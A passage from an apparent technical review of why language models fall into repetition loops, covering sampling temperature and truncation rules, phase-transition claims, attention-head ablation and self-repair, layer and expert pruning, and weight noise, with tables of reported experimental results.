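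Every step is easy to learn except the one at the root, where the model must choose the right path before following any of them. If it cannot tell the five paths apart, it minimises its training loss by giving each one a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14 and the jump its correct probability of 0.3. Greedy decoding then jumps back to the start, returns to the root, and repeats this loop indefinitely. Three paths would be enough to cause this, since 0.7/3 is below 0.3.

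Raising these probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them shows what temperature can and cannot repair:

| T | Takes any path from the root | Takes the right path | Right path, perfect learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 2% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 10% | 84% |
| 1 | 70% | 14% | 70% |

At a higher temperature, the walk stops looping and wanders away from the root, but only one departure in five is on the right path. Even at very high temperatures, the chance of taking the right path cannot exceed one in six, because there are six possible moves.

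The trained transformer behaved much as in this calculation. Under greedy decoding, it mostly alternated between the start and the root, and it reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for picking a path at random. When the training walks also explored wrong paths and returned, the model at T = 1 reached the goal in about 72% of cases, but its walks averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. With shorter paths, where the right choice at the root is easier to learn, the model almost never looped at any temperature.

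A second experiment removed the difficulty by training on walks that chose a path at random, followed it to its leaf and returned to the start if the leaf was wrong. The correct probability of each path is 20%, and the model learned values close to that. Small errors still favoured one or two paths, and these stayed the same on later visits to the start. Greedy decoding therefore kept revisiting them and found the goal in only 44% of cases. At the positive temperatures tested, accuracy was about 99% and walks were as short as a perfect learner's, because the errors were small enough for sampling to overcome.

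Pipis and colleagues interpret the second result as a bias of transformers towards errors that persist over time. But a perfect learner might do no better under greedy decoding. It would assign exactly 20% probability to each of the five paths, and a decoder with a fixed tie-breaking rule would choose the same path every time. The model's second choice also stayed the same in 60% of consecutive visits, although greedy decoding never selected it. Simple copying of the last choice can't explain this, but similar predictions are not surprising because successive visits follow very similar text.

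Repetitive training data can strengthen a loop once it has begun. When one training walk in a thousand only looped, the model's probability of jumping back rose towards 1 as its own loop continued, but without those walks the probability stayed roughly constant. A very small amount of repetitive text in the training data could therefore explain the growing confidence that other researchers recorded in real loops.

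All these star-graph figures come from a revised version, for which Pipis and colleagues retrained the models after a reader found an error in how padding tokens were handled. A smaller test on a real model supports the first explanation. They cut one of OpenThinker3-1.5B's solutions just before its final loop and had both student and teacher continue the text from there. At T = 0.7, 1 of the student's 50 continuations and 34 of the teacher's 50 contained a useful idea. At T = 1, the counts were 8 and 32. Because both models continued the same text, the difference must come from their weights, and raising the temperature closed only a small part of the gap. However, the test covers a single problem, and GPT-5 judged which continuations contained a useful idea.

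### When truncation makes a loop inescapable

Pipis and colleagues kept each model's default truncation settings, so their sweep does not isolate the effect of temperature. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, worked out when truncation makes a loop impossible to leave. Under top-p sampling with p above one half, the loop token is the only candidate exactly when its probability is at least p, because it then reaches the threshold alone. Min-p sampling discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's, so only the loop token remains when the runner-up falls below that fraction. If the loop token is the only candidate at every position in the loop from some repetition onward, the loop never ends.

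Whether raising the temperature can break a loop depends on the order of operations. Some software divides the logits by T before truncating. With p = 0.9 and T = 0.7, truncation then removes every other token if the loop token's original probability is at least 82.3%. At T = 2 with a single rival, the loop token would need 98.8%. Other programs, including llama.cpp by default, truncate first. The threshold then does not depend on T, so raising the temperature cannot break a loop once truncation has left only the loop token.

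Chen and Wang then measured how often real models meet the condition, using teacher forcing. They repeated sentences and other short passages up to 200 times, fed them to eleven open models, and calculated from the logits what each sampler would have done. With top-p at 0.9, 71% to 100% of the passages, depending on the model, had no exit during the last ten repetitions. Without truncation, every passage had an exit.

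The loop-length formula assumes that the loop token's lead over competing tokens stays constant. In these recordings, the lead rose steeply over the first few repetitions and then, in most cases, kept rising slowly. After 200 repetitions, the median odds in favour of the loop token ranged from about 400:1 to 66 million:1 across the models.

Even without truncation, a loop could be permanent, but only if the lead keeps growing fast enough. Chen and Wang prove that a loop has a positive probability of never ending only if the chances of escape at successive repetitions add up to a finite number. If the chance at repetition n falls as 1/n, the sum is infinite and the loop is certain to end, but if it falls as 1/n², the loop may continue for as long as the context can grow.

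In practice, a loop that a model almost never leaves is little better than one it cannot leave. Chen and Wang prompted two models 360 times per setting for structured output such as lists and tables, and counted the loops that ran to the 3,000-token limit.

| Setting | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| T = 0.6, recommended truncation | 59 | 54 |
| T = 0.6, no truncation | 53 | 40 |
| T = 1, no truncation | 24 | 0 |

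Temperature had a larger effect than removing truncation in both models, and removing truncation had little effect on Qwen3-4B. Fewer loops did not always mean better answers. From the first setting to the last, the share of requested items produced fell from 66% to 47% for Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 34% to 40% for Qwen3-4B.

Repetition penalties, which lower the logits of tokens that would repeat earlier text, have a similar weakness if their size is limited. With p = 0.9, a penalty of at most 3 raises the token probability that guarantees a closed loop only from 90% to 99.45%. DRY, a widely used penalty, grows with the length of the repeated passage but resets at every line break, colon or quotation mark, so it stays small in JSON files and dialogue. In tests on six models, all 199 loops that persisted despite DRY had at most seven tokens between resets. Adding a penalty that grows with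 the number of repetitions reduced the number of loops that reached the length limit from 150 to 0 in 1,800 responses.

### Coding agents at T = 2

At high temperatures, the opposite risk is that the sampler admits too many tokens. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared truncation rules on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent repairs real software by issuing commands. An attempt succeeds only if the repaired program passes its tests.

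They applied temperature before truncation. The table shows how many tokens each rule typically kept while ten models wrote long texts, and how many of 50 software issues an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B solved.

| Rule | Tokens kept, T = 1 | Tokens kept, T = 2 | Issues solved, T = 1 | Issues solved, T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | all | all | 46% | 0% |
| Top-p 0.9 | 2 | about 90,000 | 46% | 0% |
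| Top-H 0.4 | 1 | 54 | 56% | 18% |
| P-less | 1 | 21 | 48% | 58% |
| Min-p 0.1 | 1 | 14 | 46% | 48% |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 1 | 1 | 52% | 52% |

Top-H limits the entropy of the kept tokens. P-less keeps each token whose probability is at least the chance that two random draws from the model's distribution give the same token. Top-nσ keeps tokens whose logits lie within n standard deviations of the highest logit. Temperature divides every logit by the same number, which scales the distances between logits and their standard deviation equally, so top-nσ keeps the same tokens at every temperature.

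In a separate test on 100 issues at T = 2, the same model solved 51 with top-nσ and 50 with P-less, but none with top-p, top-k, Top-H or no truncation. On 100 new issues, three Qwen3.5 models each solved between 46 and 62 with top-nσ, but again none with top-p or Top-H.

These agents do not show that a model can work with noisy text. In the writing test, top-nσ kept a median of one token, so temperature had no effect at half or more of the steps. Decoding with top-nσ at T = 2 is probably much closer to greedy decoding than the temperature suggests. Top-k better shows the effect of noise. It kept about 50 tokens at any temperature, and at T = 2 that was enough to garble the agent's commands within a few turns.

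Very little sampling noise can make a long task fail. If one token in a thousand is bad enough to ruin a command, the chance of no such error is 90% over 100 tokens but only 0.005% over 10,000. This exaggerates the risk, because an agent can recover from some errors, but it illustrates why sampling rules that give equal results on short texts can differ so much on long tasks. When Roush and colleagues applied temperature after selecting the candidate tokens, min-p, P-less and Top-H no longer collapsed.

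Faulty token selection has also affected deployed systems. ChatGPT produced nonsense for some users in February 2024. OpenAI traced the bug to the step that chooses the numbers that represent tokens, where code gave wrong results on certain GPU configurations. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three faults had degraded Claude's answers. One involved a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned the wrong ones. Neither company blamed the trained weights. Strange output, and any strange activations that follow it, can therefore come from an undamaged network that receives badly chosen tokens.

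### Claims of a phase transition

Between loops at low temperatures and nonsense at high ones, some physicists see a phase transition, comparable to the point at which a heated magnet loses its magnetisation. Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, tested this mainly on Pythia-160M, a small open model, without any truncation. In the version they revised in June 2026, they generated 10,000 texts for each temperature and length and replaced every word with its part of speech. They then measured the integrated correlation

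τ = N × Var(m)

where N is the number of words and m is the share of proper nouns in a text. If distant words are unrelated, longer texts average out their differences, the variance falls as 1/N, and τ levels off. If each text keeps a character of its own, the variance stays the same and τ grows in proportion to N.

Loops produce this growth. If half the texts get stuck in a loop with no proper nouns and the other half in one with 30% proper nouns, the variance is 0.0225 at any length, so τ is about 11.5 for 512 words and 23 for 1,024. Nakaishi and colleagues found that τ grew linearly below T ≈ 1 and levelled off above it. They conclude that τ diverges at a critical temperature of about 1, where correlations between words fell off as a power of the distance between them, with an exponent of about 0.2. Larger Pythia models and models of five other languages gave similar results.

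A phase transition in the strict sense exists only in the limit of infinite length, and these sequences had at most 1,024 words. At this length, a correlation that lasts 5,000 words would look the same as one that never ends. The problem is worse near the supposed transition, because a power law with exponent 0.2 makes τ grow as N^0.8. Doubling the text then multiplies τ by 1.74, which is hard to distinguish from the factor of 2 expected below the transition.

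A model's fixed context window also gives reason to expect no true divergence. If the model samples from its full vocabulary at any temperature above zero, it can reach every possible window from every other, so the influence of the text's opening must eventually disappear. Its τ therefore levels off at every such temperature, although at low temperatures this could take too long to measure. A true divergence would require a context window that grows with the text.

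Selecting texts by length could add to the effect. Nakaishi and colleagues analysed only texts longer than N words, and a looping text seldom ends on its own, so longer samples may contain a larger proportion of loops.

They also report that the model predicted human text best near T = 1. Training adjusts the model to predict human text at that temperature, so the best fit should be close to it with or without a transition. The result is therefore weak evidence for their claim that natural language itself lies near a critical point. Their training results are more informative, because they show that the effect of temperature on τ depends on something the model learns from text. Temperature made no difference to τ in the first steps of training, and the contrast between low and high temperatures appeared only after about 100 steps.

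Other studies place the change at different temperatures. *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them* (2025) reports a transition at about 0.8 and power-law correlations over distances of up to 2,000 words for temperatures between 0.7 and 1. *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) defines a quantity analogous to energy and finds the same critical temperature for models of different sizes. A GPT-2 experiment by Bahamondes puts the onset of deterministic text near 0.1. *Natural Language Statistical Features of LSTM-generated Texts* (2018) finds that vocabulary in text from an LSTM, a recurrent network rather than a transformer, grows at the same rate as in the source text, the works of Dickens, at a temperature between 0.8 and 0.9. A critical temperature can vary between models, but these studies also measure different things, so the changes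 they report are weak evidence of a single transition.

Power-law correlations do not require a critical point. In *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) sampled from artificial grammars whose exact next-token probabilities they could calculate, so training error could not affect the results. In these grammars, a symbol at the top of a tree produces the symbols below it, which produce others in turn, down to the tokens. At every temperature they tested, the information that one token carries about another fell roughly as a power of the distance between them. The exponent changed smoothly with temperature, with no sign of a critical point.

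The tree explains the power law. In a simplified version with two branches at each node, doubling the distance between two tokens adds only two steps to the path between them through the tree. If each step multiplies the correlation by 0.8, doubling the distance multiplies it by 0.64. The shared information depends on the square of the correlation, so it falls to about 41% of its previous value. Because each doubling reduces the shared information by the same factor, it follows a power law in distance.

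The grammars have no equivalent of an induction head, so they cannot show whether loops cause a transition in real models, and Kühn and Rosenow do not claim otherwise. Some of their fits at high temperatures use as few as three levels of the tree. The safest reading of these results is that text changes character between about T = 0.7 and T = 1 in the models tested without truncation, and that nobody has shown the change to be a singularity.

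### Paraphrase chains

Repetition can also arise across separate runs of a model. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase a sentence 50 times in a row, giving them only the latest version each time. Under greedy decoding, most chains soon settled on one sentence or a short cycle. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue".

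The finite-state argument explains these cycles, although it cannot account for early loops in ordinary text. The whole state is one sentence, so once greedy decoding returns to an earlier sentence, it repeats the same sequence from there. Copies never accumulate in the context, so the growing confidence seen in ordinary loops does not contribute.

Sampling at T = 0.7 with top-p at 0.9 produced many more distinct sentences and delayed exact repeats. A chain that drew evenly from about 1,600 sentences would typically take some 50 steps to repeat one, so a long run without a repeat can come from a limited set of paraphrases. Alternating between two prompts or two models also increased variety, but some sentences still recurred. Whole paragraphs rarely repeated exactly, though individual sentences within them did.

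### Inside the model at high temperature

None of these temperature studies recorded hidden states. Ugail and Howard recorded them at T = 2.5, but their index cannot show how the network handles noisy text. The rest of the evidence is indirect.

A retrieval test by Roush and colleagues comes closest to holding the text fixed. They hid 16 key-value pairs in novels of up to a million tokens and asked the models for each value. At a million tokens and T = 1.5, the models retrieved 75% of the values with top-nσ but only 59% with top-p. Every sampler started from the same context and therefore the same logits, so the gap began with how the samplers chose tokens. Under greedy decoding, the entropy of the first answer token rose with context length, from 0.02 at 8,000 tokens to 0.37 at a million, so more wrong answers were plausible enough to be sampled at a high temperature.

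Roush and colleagues suspect that unlikely tokens also make the next predictions worse, so that errors accumulate. Their long stories provide only weak support for this. An AI judge scored each passage from 1 to 10. At T = 1, scores fell from about 5 to 2.5 over 16,000 tokens under every truncation rule. With top-k at T = 1.5, they fell from 3.2 to 1.5. Scores roughly halved in both cases, so the noisier context did not clearly speed up the decline, although scores this low had little room to fall. Returning the temperature to 1 partway through a story would be a better test, because it would show whether the model can recover from the noise already in its context.

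None of the studies above tested whether models represent their context as noisy, so this also remains unclear. The hidden states do not record the temperature itself, but a model could still detect noise, because a later position can attend to an earlier one and compare the tokens predicted there with the token that followed.

A classifier could recognise noisy contexts from hidden states simply because the noise is obvious from the text, so its success would not show whether the model treats its context as unreliable. Near-perfect loop classifiers have the same limitation. A more informative experiment would place the same error-free paragraph after a noisy passage and after a fluent but irrelevant one, then compare the model's predictions within the paragraph. If the model treats the noisy context as unreliable, its next-token entropy should stay higher after the noisy passage than after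 the irrelevant one.

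## Removing attention heads and other parts

Removing an attention head, unlike changing the sampling temperature, can alter a model's computation as well as its text. Researchers remove heads either to make a model smaller (pruning) or to measure what a head contributes (ablation). In both cases, something must replace the head's output, and the choice of replacement affects the result.

### Zero, mean and resampled output

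Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over many texts, and resampling uses its output on another text.

Suppose a head adds 0.9 to the logit of the correct next token in the current text, 0.6 on average over many texts, and 0.1 in an unrelated text picked at random. Zero ablation then lowers the logit by 0.9, mean ablation by 0.3 and resampling by 0.8. Two thirds of the head's contribution is a constant that doesn't depend on the current text. Zero ablation removes this constant too, so it overstates how much the head responds to the text. Resampling brings in information from an unrelated text, so its result depends on which text is picked.

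*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) compared these methods on randomly chosen individual values inside the heads, rather than on whole heads. It added a fourth method, which sets each value to its most common level. The table shows how often two models' top choice for the next token was correct. When intact, OPT 1.3B scored 55.1% and Mistral 7B scored 60.1%.

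| Replacement | OPT, half replaced | Mistral, half replaced | OPT, 90% replaced | Mistral, 90% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common value | 44.5% | 51.3% | 12.8% | 11.7% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 49.7% | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Resampled, random tokens | 27.5% | 26.1% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Resampled, generated text | 29.9% | 17.9% | 5.6% | 4.1% |

The first three methods give similar results because most of these values centre on zero. Resampling does much more harm, probably because it adds misleading information as well as removing useful information. The ranking was different in RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, where resampling from random tokens gave the lowest loss when 90% of the values were replaced. The fraction of a model removed therefore does not fully describe the damage.

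### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

In 2019, Michel and others showed that models could lose individual heads with little drop in performance. In the same year, Voita and others concluded that specialised heads contribute most to performance and that the rest can be pruned. Later work on language models showed that a head can contribute a lot in the intact model and still be removable if later parts make up for its loss, so being removable is weak evidence that a head was doing little.

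A head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to a token's logit while every other component keeps its original value. The total effect of removing the head is the change in that logit once all later components have recomputed their outputs. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the gap as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

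If a head's direct effect on a logit is 0.5 but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Both measurements use the same text, so self-repair comes from the model's computation rather than from a change in the text.

Researchers first noticed this kind of compensation in GPT-2-small, where backup heads took over a naming task after the main heads were removed. They suspected the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages spare capacity. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, which showed that dropout is not a necessary cause.

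They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport a baseball player plays, and replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They then compared how much each later layer added to the logit of the model's top-ranked token before and after the replacement. In their examples, one later attention layer added more than before, and the other attention layers hardly changed. In the middle of the network, the changes in later attention layers and MLPs together offset about 70% of the drop in the logit.

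McGrath and colleagues measured only the part of each layer's output that affects one token's logit, so a layer's activations could change in many other directions even if its measured contribution stayed the same.

### Where the compensation comes from

Later attention heads compensate for a missing head by taking over part of its job. Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that if several heads can do the same job, the first to do it may leave a signal in the residual stream that the job is done, and removing that head also removes the signal. They found a head in layer 21 of GPT-2-medium that is consistent with this idea. Adding three times the head's own output to the residual stream before it reduced the head's direct effect.

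MLPs compensate differently, by no longer cancelling part of the removed head's effect. Suppose an attention head adds 1 to a token's logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7. Without the head, the MLP no longer subtracts, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The other 0.7 counts as self-repair, although nothing has replaced the head. In the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, the MLPs' share of the compensation grew with depth, reaching almost all of it by layer 23 of 32.

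The final normalisation also contributes. This step divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the new divisor S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. Rushing and Nanda show that, if no other component reacts,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

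If the original logit is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. More than half of the 0.5 loss seems to have been repaired.

But the normalisation scales every logit, including those of competing tokens. If a rival token has a logit of 14 and the head did not affect it, the gap between the two tokens is 1 before the removal and 0.51 afterwards. Without the change in scale it would be 0.50, so the normalisation does almost nothing to restore the gap, which determines the relative probability of the two tokens. Scaling the logits by 1.02 has the same effect on the probabilities as lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.98.

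The ablation method also affects how often the divisor shrinks. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, the divisor shrank for 91% of tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

Rushing and Nanda put the normalisation's share at about 30%, but describe it in one place as a share of the self-repair and in another as a share of the head's direct effect. They also capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 before averaging, which inflates the result because negative errors become zero while positive ones remain. If the true share were zero and the measurements scattered around it with a standard deviation of 50 points, the capped average would still be about 20%. They treat the figure as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise estimate.

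### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda removed single heads and measured the effect on up to a million tokens of ordinary text, using models from several families, including GPT-2-medium. For many heads in the later layers, there was some self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the loss, so the correct token's logit rose.

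A few MLP neurons often accounted for much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the single most helpful neuron restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The most helpful neurons varied between tokens, so they did not form a fixed repair circuit. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful for more than 16% of the tokens examined. Picking the best of thousands of neurons for each token exaggerates their importance, and many other neurons made smaller changes that cancelled out.

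Induction heads may be an exception to self-repair. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token do not seem to be repaired. This would fit the sharp loss of pattern recognition that Doan and colleagues saw after removing a small fraction of heads from Llama-3.1-8B.

### Which heads matter in another training run

A result about a particular head may hold for only one trained copy of a model. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 small designs with 2 to 12 layers, most of them 50 times each, starting from different random weights. They matched each head to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another copy. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. Heads in the middle layers were generally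 the least stable, and the gap was wider in deeper models. Limiting the size of the weights more strongly during training made the heads more stable without making the models worse.

They also set each head's output to zero in turn and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In deeper layers, removing the heads that varied most between copies tended to harm prediction more than removing other heads in the same layer. The evidence is weak, since Bali and colleagues describe the correlations within layers as small and noisy. With eight heads in a layer, a correlation has to exceed 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level.

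Self-repair could explain part of the pattern. Zeroing a head measures its total effect, which is small if other heads can compensate. An unusual head may lack both a close substitute in its own copy of the model and a close match in another copy. Consistent with this, the heads in the unstable middle layers also differed most from one another.

The residual stream was more similar across copies than the heads were. The two comparisons used different measures of similarity, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, the difference suggests that findings about hidden states are more likely to carry over to a retrained model than findings about a particular head, such as head 5 in layer 12.

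### Missing layers and long reasoning

Removing a layer takes out both its attention heads and its MLP. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) used three existing methods to remove one to three layers from two reasoning models, s1.1-7B and the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. ShortGPT removes the layers that change the direction of the hidden state least, reverse-order pruning keeps the final layer and removes the ones just before it, and LaCo merges neighbouring layers.

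Which layers seem redundant to remove under ShortGPT can depend partly on the text used to measure them. For Qwen3-8B, the method selected layers 20, 17 and 21 using measurements from general prose, but layers 2, 3 and 1 using measurements from maths problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, the selection hardly changed.

As ShortGPT removed more layers from Qwen3-8B, the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell only gradually. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, which need solutions of thousands of tokens, its accuracy fell to near zero once a tenth of the layers were gone. The effect of removing a single layer is less clear. In their introduction, Wang and colleagues describe removing one layer as causing a collapse, but they later report that Qwen3-8B still benefited from longer reasoning without one layer and broke down when two or three were removed.

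They then tried to restore accuracy by changing the temperature. The table gives the pruned model's accuracy on the AIME problems with up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning, averaged over the three pruning methods.

| Temperature | One layer removed | Two layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.3% | 8.5% |
| 0.4 | 43.0% | 13.3% |
| 0.7 | 48.2% | 12.2% |
| 1 | 44.8% | 14.8% |
| 1.5 | 22.6% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0% |
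| 3 | 0% | 0% |

No temperature restored the model's original performance. With two layers missing, the best result was about 15%, so token sampling clearly did not account for all of the damage. The failures at high temperatures are less informative because the sweep did not include the intact model. Intact models can also fail at these temperatures, as the coding agents tested by Roush and colleagues did.

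Pruning also made loops more common, though not in every case. The next table gives the share of responses in which the same 30-gram occurred at least ten times.

| Pruning | s1.1-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 10% |
| ShortGPT, one layer | 83% | 40% |
| ShortGPT, two layers | 87% | 100% |
| Reverse-order, one layer | 97% | 53% |
| Reverse-order, two layers | 63% | 87% |
| LaCo, one layer | 77% | 3% |
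| LaCo, two layers | 100% | 10% |

All these figures are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests a single response to each of 30 problems. The difference between 3% and 10% would then be one looping response versus three, which could be chance, but most of the increases are far too large to be chance.

A pruned model that rarely loops can still be damaged in other ways. LaCo did not make Qwen3-8B loop more, but it harmed the model's reasoning. After very light fine-tuning, the LaCo version with one layer merged solved 17% of the AIME problems, compared with 43% for ShortGPT and 57% for reverse-order pruning. More extensive fine-tuning almost eliminated loops in every pruned model but did not restore its reasoning. In one example, a fine-tuned model stopped repeating itself but reached a wrong answer.

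Wang and colleagues also conclude that pruning makes the text less varied, based on a score for how similar a text's sentences are to one another. Their figures support this in only half of the twelve comparisons. All four models pruned in reverse order produced more varied text than the originals by this measure, even though they looped much more.

### Missing experts and loops

The cleanest evidence that removing parts can cause loops comes from a mixture-of-experts model. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (Jha, 2026) compares Ornith-1.5-122B, which has 256 experts in each of its 48 layers and selects eight for each token, with a pruned version that kept 64 experts per layer, chosen by how strongly the model used them on sample texts. Both versions stored their weights at a precision of about 2 bits, and the remaining experts were byte-identical, so the comparison isolates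 the effect of removing experts.

Each version attempted 120 programming problems at T = 0.6, with a limit of 16,384 tokens.

| Model | Solved | Looped until the limit | Reached the limit without looping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 experts, 2-bit | 71 | 44 | 0 |
| 256 experts, 2-bit | 107 | 0 | 11 |
| 256 experts, 4-bit | 110 | 0 | 8 |

Loops account for 44 of the pruned model's 49 failures. The pruning left every attention head in place, including any induction heads. The model may have still been able to copy as well as before but been less able to work out the next step, which would make repetition relatively more likely. Jha did not test the mechanism. He notes that a pruned model is an imperfect copy of the original, much like the student models that Pipis and colleagues found to loop more than their teachers.

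The removal made loops more likely but not inevitable. On 130 new problems, the pruned model solved 89 at the first attempt and 104 when it was allowed up to three attempts, starting again if a response looped. These runs used a presence penalty, which lowers a token's logit by a fixed amount, here 1.5, if the token has already appeared. On the original 120 problems, the penalty reduced loops from 44 to 25 and raised the number solved from 71 to 86.

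By contrast, a frequency penalty of only 0.1 reduced accuracy from 43% to 16% in Qwen3-8B with one layer removed. This is probably because a frequency penalty grows with each use of a token, while the presence penalty never lowers a token's logit by more than 1.5. Long calculations have to reuse digits, and at 0.1, a digit that has appeared a hundred times has its logit lowered by 10.

Jha also restored two experts per layer and trained small corrections to the others. With the same penalty and three attempts, this version solved 116 of the 130 problems. Final failures from loops fell from nine to four, and finished but wrong answers fell from 16 to eight. Both kinds of failure roughly halved, so the repair does not seem to have acted on loops in particular. An earlier weight edit aimed specifically at loops had failed on new problems.

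These results concern one model and an extreme degree of pruning. They also don't show how the activations in a pruned model's loop differ from those in an intact model's loop. Chen and Wang found that intact models predict the next copy with near certainty once the context contains many copies. If the intact Ornith model received a long loop written by its pruned version, it would probably continue the loop too. Removing the experts may therefore mainly affect how a loop starts, with the repeated text then keeping it going.

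### The 48 heads removed from GPT-2-medium

Ugail and Howard removed 48 of GPT-2-medium's 384 attention heads, or 12.5%. Each head has about 262,000 weights, so the removal affected about 12.6 million weights, or 3.6% of the model's total. That share is similar to one layer of Qwen3-8B and much smaller than three quarters of Ornith's experts.

However, the damage was highly concentrated in the last four blocks, which lost three quarters of their heads and have little of the network after them to compensate. A head in block 20 is followed by only 12 surviving heads in blocks 21 to 23, four MLPs and the final normalisation. Only the block's MLP and the final normalisation come after a head in block 23, because the surviving heads in that block run in parallel with it and don't receive its output.

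Any self-repair would have taken place in these top blocks, far above the four blocks that Ugail and Howard recorded. Their GPT-2 texts, which each ended at 256 tokens, were also too short to show much of the damage that pruning does to long reasoning. In Jha's experiment, an automatic repetition check typically stopped a looping response after about 6,000 tokens.

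## Adding noise to weights and activations

Weight noise slightly changes every number in a matrix, whereas pruning removes a few parts of a model completely. The effect of the noise depends on its size, on the layers above it and, once the model starts generating text, on whether any token changes.

### The first-order effect of weight noise

Suppose the entries of a weight matrix W with m rows have mean zero and standard deviation σ. An experimenter adds a noise matrix E, whose entries are independent and have standard deviation εσ. The output for an input x changes from Wx to Wx + Ex. Each entry of Ex is a sum of many independent terms with a total variance of ε²σ²‖x‖², where ‖x‖ is the length of x. Therefore

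‖Ex‖ ≈ ε σ √m ‖x‖

If x has no particular relation to W, the same reasoning gives ‖Wx‖ ≈ σ√m‖x‖, and the relative change is ε. Noise of 0.1 standard deviations, the level Ugail and Howard used in GPT-2-medium, changes the output by about 10% of its length. The change points in a random direction, which in 1,024 dimensions is almost at right angles to Wx, so the output turns by about 6 degrees but becomes only 0.5% longer.

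Matrices stretch some inputs more than others, and the general rule is

relative change = ε × (typical stretch) / (stretch of x)

where the typical stretch, σ√m, is the root-mean-square over all input directions. An input that W stretches five times as much as usual changes by only 2%, while one that it stretches a fifth as much changes by 50%. Even a square matrix of random numbers stretches its strongest direction by twice the typical amount, which halves the effect. If training has aligned a layer's usual inputs with its strong directions, noise does less damage than the 10% suggests.

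Two noised matrices in a row give

(W₂ + E₂)(W₁ + E₁)x = W₂W₁x + E₂W₁x + W₂E₁x + E₂E₁x

The two middle terms are each about 10% of the original output. They are uncorrelated, so together they come to about 14%. The last term, which a first-order calculation omits, is about 1%. A block adds its output to the residual stream. If that output is a quarter as long as the stream, a 14% change in the output changes the stream by 3.5%.

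The experimenter draws the weight noise E once and keeps it for every token, so similar inputs receive similar errors. In a loop, the inputs nearly repeat, so the errors do too. Weight noise therefore shifts an activation time series without adding the token-to-token jitter that fresh activation noise would add.

Storing weights in fewer bits, known as quantisation, causes errors of comparable size. Rounding to evenly spaced levels a distance Δ apart gives errors with a standard deviation of Δ/√12. If the levels cover four standard deviations of the weights on either side of zero, this is 0.9% of the weights' standard deviation with 8 bits and 15% with 4 bits. Practical methods reduce the error by fitting the levels to small groups of weights. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tests models with Gaussian noise of 0.9 to 2.5% of each layer's norm. The noise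 in GPT-2-medium was at least four times larger than that, but smaller than the error from simple 4-bit rounding. Coarser rounding does not always do much harm. Jha's unpruned model solved almost as many programming problems at about 2 bits per weight as at 4.

### How much noise a model tolerates

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) added growing amounts of Gaussian noise to all the weights of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Scores for knowledge, school mathematics, programming and refusing harmful requests stayed level up to some amount of noise, then collapsed. Programming scores collapsed at lower noise than general knowledge scores in Llama and Qwen, as did refusal scores in Mistral. Scores for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters declined smoothly instead, and scores for larger models stayed level up to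 larger amounts of noise.

Each plot shows a single random direction, but Chen and colleagues also tested how typical these directions are. For refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, they conclude with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the score unchanged at a noise scale of 0.01. This one-sided bound requires about 44 random directions with no failures. The noise scale is an absolute amount added to each weight, so 0.01 is 10% of the standard deviation in a matrix where that is 0.1, but 50% where it is 0.02.

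A noised model can keep its benchmark score and still have different activations, partly because it writes different text. Chen and colleagues report that the probabilities it assigns to text change smoothly as noise is added, with no level region. Its sentences often have a different structure even under greedy decoding, although the final answer is still correct.

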